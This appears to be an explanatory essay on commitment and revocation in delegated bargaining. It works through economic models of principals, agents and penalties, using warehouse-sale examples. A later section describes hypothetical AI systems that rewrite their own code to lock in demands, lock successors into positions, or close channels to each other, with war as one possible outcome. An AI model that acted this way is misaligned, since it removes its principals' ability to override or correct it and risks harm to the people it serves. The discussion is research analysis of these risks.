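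It also matters who receives the money. Suppose the buyer promises to pay the *seller* a penalty of 3 for every 1 by which the price exceeds 520,000. The two can then agree on a price of 527,500 with a penalty of 22,500. The seller receives 550,000 in total, the same as if the buyer had made no commitment. A penalty that supports a demand must therefore go to somebody else, as the forfeit in Schelling's bet did, or be lost. A penalty for breaking a promise to the seller should go to the seller, because it makes up for what the seller loses when the buyer breaks the promise.

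### Paying to override after a large shock

The buyer may not always want the highest revocation cost it can get, because circumstances can change after a commitment. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) point out that policymakers avoid strong commitments to an exchange rate in large part because a stronger commitment makes it more costly to deviate. A government that has promised a fixed rate may later face a crisis in which it badly needs to let the currency fall.

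The economist Susanne Lohmann examined this problem for central banks in 1992. Her model starts from the remedy described earlier, a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In a recession, this banker does less to support output and jobs than the government would like. The government therefore keeps the power to override the banker, but incurs a fixed cost when it uses that power.

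For example, suppose the government's loss is the square of the gap between the inflation rate it wants and the rate it gets, and that overriding the banker adds a loss of 1. In a mild recession, the government wants inflation of 1% and the banker wants 0.5%. The government's loss from the gap is only 0.25, so it doesn't override the banker. In a severe recession, the government wants 4% and the banker wants 2%. If the banker insisted on 2%, the government would lose 4, so it would override the banker and lose only 1. The banker foresees this and lets inflation rise to 3%. The government's loss is then exactly 1, so it has no reason to override, and the banker avoids the 4% that the government would have imposed.

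The government thus gets a larger response to severe recessions without ever using its override. If the override cost nothing, the government would get its way in every recession, however mild, and the public would therefore expect higher inflation. If the cost were prohibitive, the banker would keep inflation at 2% even in the severe recession. Lohmann showed that the government does best with a cost between these extremes.

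The form of the cost matters as well as its size. In Jensen's model, small changes to the bank's contract carry a disproportionately small cost, so the government always makes some change. With a fixed cost like Lohmann's, the government resists small temptations completely and gives in to large ones. A fixed cost is useful if the small temptations damage credibility and the large shocks are real emergencies.

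A commitment that can be revoked at a price suits a standing policy better than a final offer, because the other side can give the principal a strong reason to revoke a final offer simply by refusing it. Suppose a warehouse buyer's agent makes a final offer of 520,000, and the buyer can override the agent only by calling a special board meeting that costs 10,000. The seller refuses and says it wants 530,000. The buyer now stands to lose a deal that would be worth 70,000 to it at the new price, so it will call the meeting if it believes the seller. To rule out every higher price, the meeting would have to cost at least 80,000, which is the buyer's whole gain at 520,000.

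### A promise with a price for leaving

The counterparty to a promise may not object if the principal changes its mind, provided the compensation is high enough. Suppose the buyer has signed a contract at 520,000 and then loses the customer whose goods it was going to store. The warehouse is now worth only 450,000 to the buyer, so it would lose 70,000 by completing the purchase. The seller still values the building at 500,000 but would have to spend 30,000 to put it back on the market. If the buyer withdraws without paying anything, the seller is left with the equivalent of 470,000, which is 50,000 less than the contract price.

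The building is now worth 20,000 more to the seller than to the buyer, even after the cost of relisting. Whether it stays with the seller depends on the contract's penalty for withdrawal.

| Penalty for withdrawing | What the buyer does | Buyer's loss | What the seller ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | withdraws | 10,000 | 480,000 |
| 50,000 | withdraws | 50,000 | 520,000 |
| 60,000 | withdraws | 60,000 | 530,000 |
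| 80,000 | buys the building | 70,000 | 520,000 |

With a penalty of 50,000, the seller is exactly as well off as if the buyer had kept the promise, and the buyer saves 20,000. With any penalty between 50,000 and 70,000, both are better off than if the sale had gone ahead. A penalty above 70,000 prevents withdrawal and wastes 20,000, because the building goes to the party that values it less.

A low penalty causes a different kind of waste. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 and the building's value to the buyer falls only to 505,000. Completing the purchase would cost the buyer 15,000, so it withdraws and saves 5,000. The seller receives 10,000 but loses the 50,000 it would have gained from the sale. The sale should have gone ahead, since the building was worth 35,000 more to the buyer than to the seller.

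A penalty agreed in advance saves the buyer and seller from having to negotiate a release later. Without one, the buyer could still offer the seller 60,000 to cancel the sale, and both would gain 10,000 compared with completing it. This works if the two sides can negotiate quickly and the seller believes the buyer's account of its losses. But the seller may hold out for nearly 70,000, or doubt that the buyer has really lost its customer.

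The parties could instead list in the contract the events that would cancel the sale, such as the loss of the buyer's main customer. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why this is often impractical, especially for automated agents. The principal may not know everything that could happen, or may find it too laborious to program it all into the agent. The number of combinations of events can become enormous. And if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. With a fixed penalty for leaving, the seller doesn't need to find out whether the buyer has really lost its customer, because the buyer will pay 50,000 only if completing the sale would cost it more.

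### Contracts that automated agents may leave

Sandholm and Lesser studied software agents that negotiate contracts for separate owners. Earlier systems of this kind usually treated every contract as final. Some systems of cooperating agents allowed cancellation without compensation, but this was acceptable only because those agents accepted wasting effort for one another. Sandholm and Lesser proposed that each contract state a price and two penalties, one for each side, and that either side could leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. The size of the penalty determines how binding the contract is, from no commitment at all when the penalty is zero to nearly irrevocable when it is high.

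They showed that such contracts can make a deal possible where an irrevocable contract cannot. In their example, a customer needs a task done and a supplier can do it. The customer may later find another supplier at any price from 0 to 100, all equally likely, so it expects to pay 50 if it waits. The supplier may later find another job paying anything from 0 to 110, so it expects to earn 55 if it waits. The customer will not commit irrevocably to paying more than 50, and the supplier will not commit irrevocably to accepting less than 55, so they cannot agree.

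Now suppose they sign at 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the customer and 20 for the supplier. The customer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, because it then saves more than the penalty. The supplier leaves if it is offered more than about 87. The customer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 46, and the supplier's expected income rises from 55 to about 62. Both gain because each can take an unusually good offer and compensate the other.

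In this version, the supplier must announce its decision first. It leaves only if the other job pays more than 87, even though anything above 72.5 would cover the contract price plus its penalty. It holds out because there is a 22.5% chance that the customer will leave if the supplier stays, in which case the supplier avoids paying 20, receives 30 and can still take the other job. When the two decide at the same time, both can have this reason to wait, and they may stay in a contract that both would be better off leaving. Sandholm and Lesser call this strategic breach, and their main result is that contracts with an exit can improve on irrevocable ones despite it.

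Their proof uses the same rule as the penalty of 50,000 in the warehouse example. Suppose the customer might find a price below what the supplier expects to earn elsewhere. The proof sets the customer's penalty at the contract price minus the supplier's expected outside income, so the supplier loses nothing on average if the customer leaves. The customer leaves only when it gains by doing so, and it can share this gain by paying the supplier a slightly higher contract price. Both therefore expect to do better than under the irrevocable contract. The proof assumes that both sides know how likely the various outside offers are and that neither minds risk. A seller who badly needs the sale might reasonably want a penalty higher than the average loss.

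An exit also lets an agent act before it has all the information it needs. Sandholm and Lesser point out that an agent can bid on a rough estimate, do the full calculation only if it wins, and leave if the contract turns out to be bad. It can also make offers to several parties at once. The warehouse buyer's agent could bid for two buildings and pay to leave one contract if both sellers accepted. With irrevocable offers, it would have to approach the sellers one at a time or risk having to buy both buildings.

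A contract of this kind makes the principal's power to override its agent much less worrying for the counterparty. If the buyer orders its agent to withdraw, the seller receives 50,000 and is no worse off than if the sale had gone ahead, provided that 50,000 covers its loss and someone can pay it. The buyer keeps the final decision and knows what changing its mind will cost.

Who pays the penalty still matters, though for a different reason than with a demand. If the agent has to pay it, the seller is fully compensated, but the penalty doesn't deter the buyer from withdrawing. Suppose the building's value to the buyer falls only to 515,000. The buyer would withdraw to save 5,000, the agent would have to pay 50,000, and the seller would keep a building that is worth 45,000 more to the buyer. An agent that expected this would refuse to sign unless the buyer agreed to pay the penalty.

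## Can a counterparty rely on a commitment when it cannot see the power to revoke?

In Muthoo's model, a buyer gets a better price because the seller knows what the buyer would lose by backing down. Real sellers often know much less. The seller of the warehouse may have read the agent's contract but not know whether the buyer and agent have since signed a different one, or how much the buyer would lose by backing down.

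### Secret changes to the agent's instructions

Suppose the buyer publishes its contract with the agent. Only the agent may sign for the warehouse, and the agent must pay the buyer a penalty of 90,000 if it signs for more than 520,000. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, asked whether such an announcement can work if the principal and agent can secretly change the contract afterwards. It can't if the two have the same information, because the seller can reason as follows:

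1. If the seller asks for 550,000 and the contract stands, the agent will refuse in order to avoid the penalty. The buyer and the agent will both end up with nothing.
2. The penalty would pass from the agent to the buyer, so it costs the two of them nothing taken together. By signing at 550,000, they would gain 50,000 between them.
3. They can therefore write a new contract that both prefer. For example, the buyer could drop the penalty and pay the agent 5,000 for signing, which would leave the buyer with 45,000.
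4. Nobody outside has to agree to the new contract or even hear of it.
5. The seller should therefore expect the agent to sign at any price the buyer would accept, whatever the published contract says.

A buyer that foresees this gains nothing by publishing the contract. If the two sides would have split the gain equally without it, the price is still 550,000.

The argument is hard to rebut because a contract with an agent changes the outcome only if it would make the agent do something the principal would regret. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) point out in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that this is also when the principal and agent have a reason to rewrite the contract. Schelling's bet has the same weakness, since either the buyer or the seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel it.

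The buyer of the warehouse doesn't need to hide the new contract, since the seller would be glad to hear of it. Secrecy matters more when the two sides act at the same time, as they do in Caillaud and colleagues' model. Suppose a manufacturer announces that it will pay its manager for sales instead of profit, hoping that a competitor will expect it to produce more and cut its own production. If the competitor did so, the manufacturer would do better to secretly go back to paying for profit and produce somewhat less than the competitor expected. A competitor that understood this would not cut production.

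### Why an override is a bigger problem

The buyer needs the agent's consent to rewrite the contract. The agent may be hard to reach, may want more money than the change is worth, or may refuse because other clients would hear about it. An override needs no consent, because the buyer either tells the agent to sign or signs the purchase directly.

A seller who knows that the buyer can revoke the commitment alone has less reason to believe in the ceiling of 520,000 than one who knows only that the buyer and agent can renegotiate it. Economists have found several cases in which a contract keeps some of its force even though the parties can rewrite it. In each case, something prevents the principal and agent from agreeing on a change, but it does not stop a principal who can act alone.

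### When the agent knows more than the principal

Suppose that backing down would damage the agent's reputation for firmness. The damage would be 70,000 for eight agents in ten and 10,000 for the other two, and only the agent knows which figure applies. The seller turns down 520,000 and asks for 525,000. The buyer would gain 75,000 at that price, which is enough to compensate any agent. But if the buyer offers the agent 70,000 to sign, the buyer keeps only 5,000. If the buyer offers 10,000, two agents in ten accept and the buyer keeps 65,000, which is 13,000 on average. The buyer therefore offers 10,000, and most agents refuse, even though a larger payment would have left both buyer and agent better off.

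The seller can calculate that it gains 20,000 by accepting the original offer of 520,000. If it asked for almost 590,000, the highest price at which the buyer would still pay an agent 10,000, it would succeed two times in ten and gain less than 18,000 on average, so it should accept the offer. If the buyer could override the agent for nothing, it would pay 525,000 every time, and the agent's reputation would not help the buyer.

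Dewatripont (1988) found a similar contrast in a model of a firm that tries to deter a competitor from entering its market by signing a contract with its workers that commits the firm to high production if the competitor enters. When the firm and its workers have the same information, they agree to cut production once the competitor enters, so the contract doesn't deter entry. When one of them has private information, production can stay high, because a deal to cut it may give the informed side a reason to misstate what it knows. Fulghieri and Nagarajan reached much the same conclusion in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* about firms that borrow to commit themselves to aggressive production.

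Private information may protect only part of a commitment. In an example from Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, a competitor loses 1 if the established firm fights its entry and gains 2 if the firm tolerates it. Suppose fighting costs some established firms 5 and others 2, and only the firm knows its own cost. (These costs and the charges that follow are illustrative.) The firm agrees to pay a bank 6 if it fails to fight, which would make either kind of firm fight. Once the competitor has entered, however, the firm can offer the bank 1 to cancel the charge. The bank accepts, because otherwise either kind of firm would fight and pay it nothing.

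A charge of 4 works better. A firm that would lose 5 by fighting pays the charge, and a firm that would lose 2 fights. The second firm would rather pay the bank 1 than fight, but the bank can refuse because the offer might have come from a firm that would otherwise pay 4. A competitor that can't tell the firms apart will stay out if more than two thirds of such firms would fight.

In Caillaud and colleagues' model, the agents know things about themselves that their principals do not. The published contract then matters because it determines what the agent gets if it rejects a secret change. With full information, a better fallback would only increase what the principal must pay the agent to accept a change. When the principal doesn't know which kind of agent it has, an offer good enough for one kind overpays another, so the fallback also affects which changes are worth making. Whether the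 principal gains from this depends partly on whether the other side responds to tougher behaviour by becoming tougher or by giving way.

Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that contracts the other side never sees do not commit anyone if everybody knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between the principal and the agent, and that the two have the same preferences about income and effort. Outsiders can then expect the same outcomes as if the principal were acting in person. Most principals, however, have to choose terms that encourage the agent to work or that share risk with it, and these terms can make the agent a tougher bargainer as a side effect.

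For example, a buyer who can't tell how hard its agent works might pay the agent a tenth of whatever it saves below 600,000. If the agent needs at least 5,000 to make the work of completing a purchase worthwhile, it will refuse any price above 550,000, although the buyer would gain at 590,000. The buyer could offer extra pay for expensive purchases, but the agent would then have less reason to look for a cheap one. A seller who knows that buyers normally pay their agents a share of the savings can predict the refusal without seeing the contract.

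### When the principal cannot see what the counterparty did

A contract can also last because the principal doesn't know what the other side has offered. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) illustrates this with a bargaining game that Katz had analysed earlier. In warehouse terms, the seller can ask for a high price, which gives it 2 and the buyer 1, or a low price, which gives it 1 and the buyer 2. If the buyer refuses, both get nothing. A buyer acting without an agent would accept either price, so the seller would ask for the high one.

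Suppose the buyer lets an agent keep the gain from the purchase, and in return the agent pays the buyer 2 if it buys and 0.5 if it doesn't. At the high price, the agent would lose 1 by buying and 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. At the low price, it breaks even by buying. A seller who expects this contract asks for the low price, and the buyer receives 2.

If the seller asks for the high price anyway, the buyer and agent have a reason to change the contract. The agent could offer to buy and pay the buyer 1.2 instead of the 2 it would owe. The agent would lose 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the buyer would receive 1.2 instead of 0.5. But the buyer sees only whether the agent has bought, and an agent who had been quoted the low price would also like to pay less. A buyer who suspects this will reject the offer, and the agent will turn the seller down.

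Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example looks similar but ends differently. Two firms gain only if they use the same technical standard. The first firm chooses A or B, and then the second firm's agent chooses. If both use A, the first firm gains 2 and the second gains 1. If both use B, the first gains 1 and the second gains 2. The second firm wants its agent to choose B whatever the first firm chooses, so that the first firm has to choose B as well. It therefore charges the agent 2 for choosing B and 3 for choosing A.

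If the first firm chooses A anyway, the agent will lose 2 by sticking to B. So the agent offers its principal a flat 2.5 for permission to choose freely, then picks A and loses only 1.5. This time the principal has no reason to be suspicious. Under the old contract it would have received 2 whatever the first firm did, so 2.5 is better in every case. The principal accepts, and because the first firm foresees this, it chooses A.

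In the bargaining game, the outcome depends on who can see what, and on whether the buyer and agent can change their contract.

| Can the buyer and agent change the contract? | Who can see what | Price the seller asks |
|---|---|---|
| No | The seller sees the contract | Low |
| No | The seller does not see the contract | Low or high |
| Yes | The buyer can check what the seller asked | High |
| Yes | The buyer sees only whether the agent bought | Low or high |

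Where the table gives both prices, the price depends on what the seller expects. If the seller expects a tough contract, it asks for the low price, and the buyer has no reason to sign any other kind. If the seller expects the agent to accept anything, it asks for the high price, and a tough contract would only cause the buyer to lose the deal.

Not knowing the seller's price helps the buyer only while the agent cannot prove what the seller asked. If the agent could prove it, the buyer would agree to the change, and the seller could safely ask for the high price. Closer supervision of an agent can therefore weaken the principal's bargaining position. Ignorance also doesn't help if the buyer can override the agent. The buyer gains from a purchase at either price, so it can order the agent to buy without knowing which price the seller asked.

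A contract's commitment value also depends on when the parties can change it. In *The Commitment Value of Contracts under Dynamic Renegotiation*, Beaudry and Poitevin (1994) compared contracts that the parties can change only before production begins with those they can also change during production. In their model, the second kind loses all its strategic value even when there is private information, and they doubted earlier findings about the commitment value of such contracts. A power to override is usually closer to the second case because it lasts until the agent has finished its work.

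### When only the promisor knows what breaking the promise would cost

A seller who is sure that nobody can rewrite a promise may still not know how much the buyer would lose by breaking it. Li (2026) examines this problem in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*. Li uses "principal" for the party making the promise and "agent" for the counterparty deciding whether to rely on it, so Li's agent does not act on the principal's behalf. In Li's main example, the principal is a company issuing debt and the agent is an investor.

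The issuer announces an interest rate r, and the investor decides how much to lend. For each unit it borrows, the issuer gains 2 and owes 1 + r. If the issuer doesn't repay, a court gives its endowment (the assets it already has) to the investor. The endowment is therefore the issuer's revocation cost, and the issuer repays only if it owes no more than that.

Lending an amount i costs the investor i + i²/2. An investor who is sure of repayment at rate r gains ri − i²/2, which is largest when i = r. The issuer's profit is then r − r², which is largest at a rate of 0.5. But at that rate the issuer borrows 0.5 and has to repay 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and an issuer with a smaller endowment would rather give up its endowment than repay. With an endowment of 0.24, the highest rate the issuer can credibly promise is 0.2, because it then borrows 0.2 and has to repay 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.

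| Issuer's endowment | Rate it can promise, and amount it borrows | Profit if the investor knows the endowment | Profit if endowments are hidden and the smallest is 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last column shows Li's result that when endowments are hidden, every issuer earns what the weakest would earn if the investor knew how weak it was. Even an issuer with three times the weakest issuer's endowment therefore earns no more than the weakest.

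Suppose nine issuers in ten are strong, with an endowment of 0.75, and the rest are weak, with 0.24. The strong issuers can't offer 0.5 while the weak ones offer 0.2, because a weak issuer would do better by copying the strong ones. It would borrow 0.5, gain 1 from it and lose its endowment, for a net gain of 0.76 instead of 0.16.

All issuers could instead offer 0.5, with the investor accepting that the weak ones will default. The investor lends 0.35 to allow for that risk. A strong issuer repays and earns 0.175, and a weak one defaults and earns 0.46. Both do better than 0.16, so this looks stable.

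Now suppose a strong issuer offers a rate of 0.34 instead. An investor who was sure of repayment would lend 0.34, almost as much as before, and the issuer's profit would rise to about 0.22 because it pays less interest. A weak issuer would not want to make this offer. It never pays the interest, so it gains nothing from a lower rate, and even if the investor trusted it completely, it would borrow slightly less and earn 0.44 instead of 0.46. The investor can infer that the offer came from a strong issuer. Strong issuers therefore have a reason to leave the arrangement, so it breaks down.

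Strong issuers can't keep offering 0.34 either, because once they switched to it, weak issuers could earn 0.44 by copying them but only 0.16 honestly. The remaining option is for every issuer to offer 0.2. Every issuer will repay at that rate, so the investor doesn't need to know which kind it is dealing with. If an issuer offers anything else, the investor can suspect that it is weak, because weak issuers always have at least as much to gain from a change as strong ones.

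### How far Li's result reaches

The investor's conclusion about the offer of 0.34 relies on a rule called the Intuitive Criterion. When someone makes an unexpected offer, the other side should rule out anyone who would lose by making it no matter what the other side believed, as long as someone else could gain. The rule is standard, but it has a drastic effect here. In the example, strong issuers, weak issuers and the investor would all do better if everyone offered 0.5 and some defaulted. The investor would gain about 0.085, compared with 0.02 when everyone offers 0.2. Li's result doesn't depend on how common weak issuers are, so one in a thousand would be enough to hold everyone to 0.16. In that case, real investors might well keep lending at 0.5 and accept an occasional loss, instead of drawing a subtle conclusion from one unusual offer.

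Li's issuer also borrows only once. Marina Halac, Jin Li and Niko Matouschek, and Matthias Fahn and Nicolas Klein study continuing relationships, in which people keep promises to preserve the relationship. In their models, private information does affect the contract. They also select outcomes differently, looking for one that is best for the promisor or one that cannot be improved for anyone without harming someone else. Li suggests that the repetition or the selection method explains why the results differ. A buyer that returns to the same sellers every year may therefore get some credit for a revocation cost that the sellers cannot see.

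Li extends the result to promises whose breach wastes money, such as a government agency's promise to pay a supplier where the penalty for not paying compensates nobody. The result holds as long as the supplier doesn't choose its response at random. If the counterparty can refuse to deal, hidden commitment power may prevent trade. This happens when the promisor would rather have no deal than a deal on the weakest promisor's terms. Even promisors who could have made a good deal if the counterparty had known how firmly they could commit then get no deal.

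### What a principal has to show

For a promise, Li's result means that evidence helps only if it raises the worst case. Suppose an auditor certifies that an issuer has an endowment of at least 0.56. The issuer can then promise a rate of 0.4 and earn 0.24, whether it has exactly 0.56 or ten times as much. Evidence that its endowment is *probably* large would not help if it could still be 0.24. Li explains credit ratings similarly and predicts that every borrower in a rating band gets the terms that suit the weakest one.

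A principal doesn't have to disclose exactly what an override would cost it, only that the cost is at least as high as the promise requires. That minimum has to hold for every way of overriding the agent. A buyer may have made it very expensive to change its agent's instructions but still be able to sign the contract itself, replace the agent or buy through a subsidiary. Its revocation cost is the cost of the cheapest option.

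With a demand, the odds matter as well as the worst case. Suppose the buyer can exceed its ceiling of 520,000 only by calling a board meeting, which costs either 10,000 or 90,000, and the seller thinks the two are equally likely. If the seller can make one counter-offer, it should ask for just under 590,000. It gains almost 90,000 if the meeting costs 10,000 and nothing otherwise, so it gains nearly 45,000 on average, compared with 20,000 from accepting the buyer's offer. A buyer whose meeting costs 90,000 then loses the warehouse, which it would have bought for 520,000 if it had shown the seller that cost.

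The seller also needs to know whose consent the buyer would need to change a demand, and whether the buyer could secretly pay for that consent. It is difficult to prove that there has been no secret change, because a published contract is evidence only of what the buyer and agent once agreed, and they may have signed another since. Courts could help by refusing to enforce changes that the parties had not entered in a public register. An agent would then hesitate to sign at 550,000 in return for a secret payment that it could not collect in court. The register would do little to prevent an override, because a buyer who can order the agent to sign doesn't need a court. The buyer would have to prove, through legal documents or technical means, that it had given up the power to issue such an order or that using it would be expensive.

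## What happens when the agents on both sides can commit?

Suppose the seller of the warehouse hires an agent too. The buyer's agent commits to pay no more than 540,000, and on the same morning the seller's agent commits to accept no less than 560,000. Each has claimed 60,000 of the 100,000 gain from a sale. If neither agent can retreat, the sale fails, although both the buyer and the seller would have preferred either price to no sale. Muthoo's bargainers avoid this because they know each other's revocation costs and choose demands to match, but these two agents committed before they knew anything about each other.

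### Why both sides hurry

The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both do this at once, they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. It will also give in to credible threats, because it doesn't care how they came about. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely dictate what the other does. Who is first depends on what the agents know, not on clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment while it is still free to adapt to it.

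Agents also gain from learning before they commit. With a week of research, the buyer's agent might discover that the seller needs 545,000 to repay a loan, so a ceiling of 540,000 is bound to fail. But the seller's agent could use the same week to commit. Although both sides would do better if both waited, each gains by going first, so each tends to commit before it has learned enough.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two very capable AI systems each alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two rules can produce different divisions, so when the systems meet years later, each may see the other's idea of a fair demand as bullying, and they go to war.

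Kokotajlo argues that AI systems may make the commitment before they are capable enough to see the danger, because waiting to become wiser means losing the race. He also argues that threats and costly fights could be more common among AI systems than among people, because people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do it by changing its code. He was not certain that the problem is big, and the argument is weaker for agents that care about their reputation or refuse on principle to reward threats.

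The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in a research agenda published in April 2026. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. During that delay, both may lock in the demand.

An obvious fix is for each system to promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts this would work, because the other side could exploit a promise to retreat. If the seller knew that the buyer would always revoke its ceiling after a clash, the seller could demand 60,000 or more at no risk. Each system may therefore prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

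*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes what agents can do before each knows the other's final commitment. They can accept some limits on their later conduct, or spend the time thinking and developing better ways to commit. They can also open or close the channels through which they would learn of the other's commitments. An agent might close a channel to show that an early demand cannot influence it, as a buyer might stop answering the telephone. If the other agent does the same, neither learns in time that their commitments conflict. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and leaves out the developers, who might train their systems not to race to commit.

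Competition between products could push developers the other way. Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, imagine that Rita and Robert each ask an AI assistant to find a restaurant for their dinner together. Rita prefers Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. If Rita's assistant commits to a sushi restaurant first, Robert has to accept it or bypass the assistants. The assistants that obtain the most for their own users will be those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*". This hardly matters for one dinner, but it would matter if Rita and Robert were elected representatives who had left the details of a public budget to their assistants. Robert may also come to trust Rita less, without either of them realising that an assistant caused the trouble.

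All this assumes that AI systems can make commitments that others will believe. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that this will be easy. Large trained networks may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, although early writers on AI safety often imagined agents that read each other's source code. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) adds that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the lasting reputation that would make its promises credible. An agent has less reason to hurry to commit if nobody will believe it, but a real commitment that others don't believe can still end in deadlock.

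### Would an override prevent the deadlock?

A principal who can step in after a clash seems like a safeguard. Suppose both sides demand 60 of 100 (in thousands). After a clash, each principal manages to back down with probability q, independently of the other. If only one backs down, that principal gets 40 and the other side gets 60. If both back down, each gets 50, and if neither does, both get nothing.

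When both agents have committed, each side expects

100q − 50q²

which is 0 if the principals can never back down, 37.5 if q = 0.5, and 50 if they always can. A side that has *not* committed, and faces an opponent that has, gets 40 if the opponent's principal is stuck and 50 if that principal backs down. On average, it gets 40 + 10q.

Comparing the two expressions shows that committing is the better reply to a committed opponent only if q is between 0.8 and 1. Below 0.8, the game is Chicken again. Each side wants to be the only one committed, since it then expects 60 − 10q, compared with 50 if neither commits. If one side has clearly committed first, the other stays flexible and there is no deadlock.

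The danger arises when neither agent can see what the other is doing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between committing and not. For q up to 0.8, that probability is 0.2/(1 − q).

| Chance that a principal can back down (q) | Expected gain if both commit | Expected gain if only the opponent commits | How often each agent commits | Chance of deadlock |
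|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 40% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 48 | 100% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 49.5 | 49 | 100% | 1% |

As the override becomes more dependable, the agents take more risks. Up to q = 0.8, the added risk-taking cancels the override's benefit, so deadlock is as common as it would be with no override. The override does reduce deadlock if the agents don't change their behavior in response to it. Two agents that always commit would deadlock every time without an override, but only a quarter of the time if q = 0.5.

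The last row also holds only if the principals retreat whenever they can, which they may not do. Suppose q = 0.9 and the buyer finds that it can retreat but doesn't know whether the seller can. If the buyer expects the seller to retreat whenever possible, it gets 54 on average by holding out and 49 by retreating, so it would rather hold out, and so would the seller. If each principal responds by retreating only eight times in nine when it can, the chance of deadlock returns to 4%, and the principals are now playing the game of Chicken that the agents played without the override.

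### When weak commitments cause more trouble than strong ones

In the illustration, the demands were fixed at 60. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) let both sides choose their demands before they knew how costly it would be to abandon them. If the demands clash, each side learns its own revocation cost but not the other's, then decides whether to back down. Crawford found that the two can usually avoid deadlock if high revocation costs are likely, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock if high costs are unlikely enough.

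Even weak commitments can be harmful. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a simplified version in which each side can either back down freely or not at all. Suppose both sides of the warehouse sale plan to demand 50,000, and the buyer considers demanding 60,000 instead. If both later back down, they split the difference between their demands, and the buyer gets 55,000.

| After the clash | Buyer's gain | Probability if each side has a 20% chance of being stuck | Probability if the chance is 60% |
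|---|---|---|---|
| Both are stuck | 0 | 4% | 36% |
| Only the buyer is stuck | 60,000 | 16% | 24% |
| Only the seller is stuck | 50,000 | 16% | 24% |
| Both can back down | 55,000 | 64% | 16% |
| Buyer's average gain | | 52,800 | 35,200 |

Asking for more than an equal share is worth the risk when the principals are likely to be able to back down, so the equal split does not hold, but the risk is far too great when they are likely to be stuck, or unable to back down. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium carries a risk of deadlock if each side's chance of being stuck is below one half. A principal's power to override may therefore make the agents' opening demands more extreme.

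Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, reached a bleaker conclusion by assuming that commitments are irrevocable and cost a little to make. Suppose a commitment costs 1 when there is 100 to divide. If both sides commit to 50, either could save the 1 by not committing and still receive 50. But if one side doesn't commit, the other can demand everything. So either one side takes the whole gain, or both choose at random whether to commit. In the second case, if they split equally when neither commits, each commits to demanding everything 98% of the time, and they deadlock about 96% of the time. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict is for one party to have clear authority over the other.

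In their 2008 model, commitments may fail, and a side whose commitment fails has to give way. Both sides then always demand everything, because each has almost nothing to lose by trying. A side facing such a demand gets nothing if the other's commitment holds, whether or not it has also committed. If the other's commitment fails, it does better to be committed. If each commitment holds half the time, a quarter of negotiations end in deadlock, and if each holds nine times in ten, 81% do. The agents in the earlier illustration were more cautious because a side facing a demand for 60 can still be sure of 40.

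Dutta objects to the way commitments fail in this model. A side that finds it can back down doesn't have to, and has good reason to hold out if it sees that the other side can back down too. In Dutta's alternative, revocation costs can take any value within a range, and both sides learn both costs almost perfectly after the clash. As in the model from Dutta's thesis, a greedy demand then strengthens the other side's commitment. Deadlock disappears if the two sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent but tend to be high. This gives a principal another reason to show the counterparty what an override would cost.

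The timing of the override matters too. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, consider principals who give their delegates a limit for one round of talks and can set a new limit if the round fails. In this model, the sides agree in the first round. The side that receives the first offer does slightly better because it can commit to demanding the most the other side would concede to avoid another round. If each round of delay destroys a tenth of the value, the shares in a long negotiation approach 52.6 and 47.4 percent. The result requires both sides to know who makes each offer and that no limit will outlast its round. A regular chance to change an agent's instructions between rounds is thus a better safeguard than an override that might not work after a clash.

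Negotiations with more than two parties can be harder still. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, an inefficient equilibrium always exists under a unanimity rule, and an efficient one exists only if there are few parties and their commitments are *likely* to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient.

People may do better than these models predict when they share an idea of what is fair. In a laboratory experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs who could both commit mostly committed to about half, and by the later rounds they wasted almost nothing. This is somewhat encouraging for human negotiators, but Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because their ideas of fairness differed.

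### Safe Pareto improvements

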